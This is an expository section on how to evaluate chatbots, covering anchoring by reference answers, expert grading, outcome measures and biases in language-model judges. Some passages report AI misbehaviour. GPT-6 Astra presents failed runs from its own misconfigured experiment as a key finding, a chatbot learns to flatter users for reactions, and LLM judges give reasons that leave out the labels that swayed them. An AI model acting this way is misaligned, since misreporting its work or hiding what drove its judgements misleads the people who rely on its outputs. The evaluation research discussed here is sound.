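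### Reference answers and anchoring

Evaluators often give raters a model answer to compare with, hoping they will all apply the same standard. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) tested how this affects ratings. In the study, 77 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged 50 sets of replies from three simple chatbots trained on Reddit conversations. They rated each reply's readability and coherence (its relevance to the conversation), using any numbers they liked.

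About half of the workers also saw a reference reply from the Reddit data, which was given a value of 100 for both qualities. The researchers varied whether the two questions appeared on one screen or separate screens. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when raters give the same replies similar scores and near 0 when their scores have little in common.

| | No reference | Reference worth 100 |
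|---|---|---|
| Average rating, one screen | 58.9 | 72.9 |
| Average rating, separate screens | 61.3 | 69.0 |
| Agreement on readability, one screen | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Agreement on coherence, one screen | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Agreement on readability, separate screens | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Agreement on coherence, separate screens | 0.15 | 0.73 |

The reference raised the average rating towards 100 and increased agreement in three of the four comparisons. Santhanam and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. If they are right, the workers agreed more because the same number biased all their ratings, so the higher agreement is not evidence that the ratings were better.

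A reference can also improve agreement legitimately, by giving raters a common scale. Without one, when people may use any number, one may rate a good reply 10 and another 500. The experiment can't separate this effect from anchoring, because the number and the text always appeared together and the replies had no known correct score. A follow-up could assign the value 100 to a good reply for some raters and to a poor reply for others. Raters who compared replies with the example would rate an average reply lower if their example was good than if it was poor, while raters who were merely drawn to the number would rate it about the same in both cases.

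When both questions were on one screen, the workers without a reference agreed fairly well about coherence, but when each question had its own screen they hardly agreed at all (0.15). Perhaps workers who saw both questions together based both ratings on readability, and agreed about coherence only because they agreed about readability. Each of these groups had only 18 people, so the difference could also be due to chance. Separate screens cost almost nothing, though, and they roughly halved the reference's effect on the average rating, from 14 points to 8.

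### A separate form, more time and sources

Moving the rating out of the chat window is also easy. A separate form should remove any politeness towards a chatbot that asks about itself, as well as the boost that review chatbots gave to product ratings. The evidence for the politeness effect is weak, since Heyselaar's replication found none towards a desktop computer, but such a small change doesn't need strong evidence. The main risk is that fewer users will give ratings. If only delighted and furious users open the form, the results won't represent everyone else.

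Giving raters more time costs more and may not make their judgements more reliable. In Hosking and colleagues' study, hurried raters missed many errors, but Santhanam and colleagues found that slower workers agreed less with each other. In the condition with one screen and no reference, agreement on readability was 0.75 among workers who took less than the average time and 0.23 among the rest.

That doesn't show that slow raters are worse. The workers chose their own pace, some may have taken breaks, and the paper gives two conflicting counts of fast and slow workers. Careful readers may also disagree more because they notice different problems, so dropping raters who disagree with the majority might remove the most careful ones.

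Raters also have to use the time they have to check answers. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, everyone could search the internet, but most people who saw the AI's answer didn't search. An evaluator could therefore have raters look up the answer and write it down before they see the chatbot's. People without the AI spent about 1.6 minutes on each yes-or-no question, so this is practical for simple facts, but not for a legal contract. The idea is promising but unproven, because Kim and colleagues didn't compare people who searched first with people who searched afterwards.

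### Expert grading

Experts can often find a mistake without looking anything up, and they know which mistakes matter. For example, the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). No model met that standard, including the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark results, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

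In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain the grading in an earlier round, published in October. Each task has a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet, and a model's score is the share it meets. The top models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Epoch still counts that as a failed task, because a person would have to find and fix the remaining problems before anyone could use the work.

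One of those problems shows why expertise helps. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A rater who judged only whether the write-up was clear and confident could easily have approved it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an earlier Epoch trial in which a researcher thought an article by Claude Opus 4.5 looked fine on the surface but had so many problems of style and accuracy that rewriting it from scratch seemed easier.

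These examples don't measure how much expertise improves ratings, which would require lay raters to grade the same work. Epoch's staff also have a stake in whether a machine can do their jobs. If graders know that a model did the work, they may mark it down, as raters usually do with work attributed to AI. Mixing in unlabelled work by employees would reduce that risk and show whether their work meets the standard as often as the graders suppose.

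Experts also disagree. In *StoryMI* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two people with backgrounds in clinical psychology rated 120 simulated therapy conversations on six qualities, including empathy and naturalness. Their overall agreement was 0.51 on a version of Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was highest, at 0.79, for adherence to motivational interviewing, a counselling method with detailed manuals for coding what a therapist says. As with the persuasion tactics, a written standard probably made agreement easier.

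Cost is the main obstacle to expert grading, which RAND, an American research organisation, describes as too expensive and slow for large-scale evaluations. One response is to have experts write a grading standard once, so that others can apply it many times. For *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), professionals wrote realistic tasks from their own fields and a rubric for each. The medical group had 18 physicians, who averaged 8.8 years of clinical experience. However, a rubric can include only what its author anticipated, so an expert who reads the answer may spot errors that the rubric misses.

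### Measuring outcomes

An evaluator can also measure what people achieve with a system's help instead of asking for their opinions. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, this would have favoured the more hesitant system, even though people were less willing to reuse it.

An evaluation has to measure something people want for its own sake. Returning the next day is a behaviour rather than an opinion, but a chatbot could still encourage it through flattery, much as Meta's chatbot learned to get heart reactions from users. It is harder for a chatbot to use charm to help a student pass an exam without assistance or a patient take the right dose.

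Outcomes also vary for many reasons besides the chatbot, so these studies need many participants. If 64% of people get a question right with one system and 69% with another, an evaluator who asks each person one question needs about 1,400 people per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For advice about a quarrel, the outcome may take months to appear, and people may disagree about what counts as a good outcome.

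### Language models as judges

A language model can apply a rubric in seconds, so many evaluators now use an LLM judge in place of a person. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says they do this because human grading is expensive and slow, but it also cites studies suggesting that LLM judges have systematic biases.

#### Labels they don't mention

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested how labels affect two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 100 pairs of explanations from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people. After each text they added a sentence attributing it to, for instance, a human expert or a large language model, then repeated the test with the labels swapped. The table shows how many percentage points the favoured label added to a text's chance of winning.

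| Favoured label | GPT-4o, explanations | Gemini, explanations | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, against language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Human, against unknown source | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Expert, against unknown source | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Written in 2025, against 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

With only 100 pairs, the smallest effects could be due to chance. But the labels may have changed more verdicts than the table shows, because these are net figures and changes in opposite directions cancel out.

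Both judges had to give a reason for each choice. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, and neither ever mentioned a label. Preferring a recent answer or an expert's can be reasonable, since a medical explanation from 1950 may well be out of date. But if a judge relies on the date and attributes its choice to the writing, the evaluator can't tell whether relying on the date was reasonable.

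*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories shifted by 71 points when the dates were swapped, yet the dates never appeared in its reasons. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 cited the date in about half of their reasons for choosing between explanations, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. Newer models may do better. For now, swapping the labels is a much better way to look for bias than reading a judge's reasons.

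Source labels can bias both people and language models, and which they bias more varies between studies. The models in the study of Queneau's stories favoured human authorship more strongly than people did, but *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that, for logical fallacies, labels biased people more than they biased language models. An evaluator can usually prevent this bias in both by removing the labels.

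#### Recognising and preferring their own work

Removing labels doesn't hide an author's style. Marioriyad and colleagues cite research linking language models' preference for their own writing to their ability to recognise it.

Some models are now fairly good at spotting machine-written conversation. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's imitation games and asked which witness was human. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 77.9% of the time and GPT-5.5 75.9%, while the original interrogators were right in 54.6% of these games. Machines with a casual persona misled both models much more often, with accuracy falling from 95.8% to 59.0% for Claude and from 93.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5.5. People's accuracy fell by less, from 68.5% to 39.9%, but ended below chance. Both models were newer than the machines they judged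 and may have seen similar text in training. The benchmark also didn't test whether a model can recognise its own work among other machines', which is harder than telling a machine from a person.

A judge that gives its own work a high score isn't necessarily biased, because the work may be good. An evaluator can compare the score with another judge's score for the same work.

Meng and colleagues did this and found no sign of inflated scores when GPT-5 Nano rated its own therapy conversations. It gave them an average of 4.45 out of 5, while GLM-5, a model from another company, gave them 4.69. But GPT-5 Nano also gave the other leading models lower scores than GLM-5 did, and the gap was larger for them (0.57 for LLaMA and 0.47 for Phi) than for its own conversations (0.24). It ranked itself first, while GLM-5 ranked it second. GPT-5 Nano's generally lower scores could therefore hide a mild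 bias toward its own conversations.

#### Checking the judge against experts

The usual compromise is to let a language model grade everything and have experts check a sample. How well this works depends on how closely the model's ratings follow the experts'. In Meng and colleagues' study, GLM-5's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.54 for progress in the therapy, 0.31 for psychological depth and 0.03 for empathy.

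The empathy figure may understate how well GLM-5 judges empathy. The experts gave two of the models averages above 4.9 out of 5, and GLM-5 rated GPT-5 Nano just as highly, so the ratings varied too little to show much agreement. Low variation doesn't explain the gap on naturalness, where the experts gave GPT-5 Nano 3.20 and GLM-5 gave it 4.81.

Evaluators can correct for a judge's biases if they measure them. *Skewed Score*, from the AI Security Institute, proposes a statistical model that estimates a judge's biases while comparing the systems. The four-version experiment is also quick to run with a language model as the judge, because the model can rate thousands of warm and plain answers in an afternoon.

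Correction can't supply information that the judge's ratings lack, however. Suppose experts rate a random sample, the judge rates a much larger set, and the evaluator uses the sample to correct the judge's average. This reduces the number of expert ratings needed for the same precision by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between the judge's ratings and the experts'. The reduction is about 29% at a correlation of 0.54, about 10% at 0.31, and almost nothing at 0.03.
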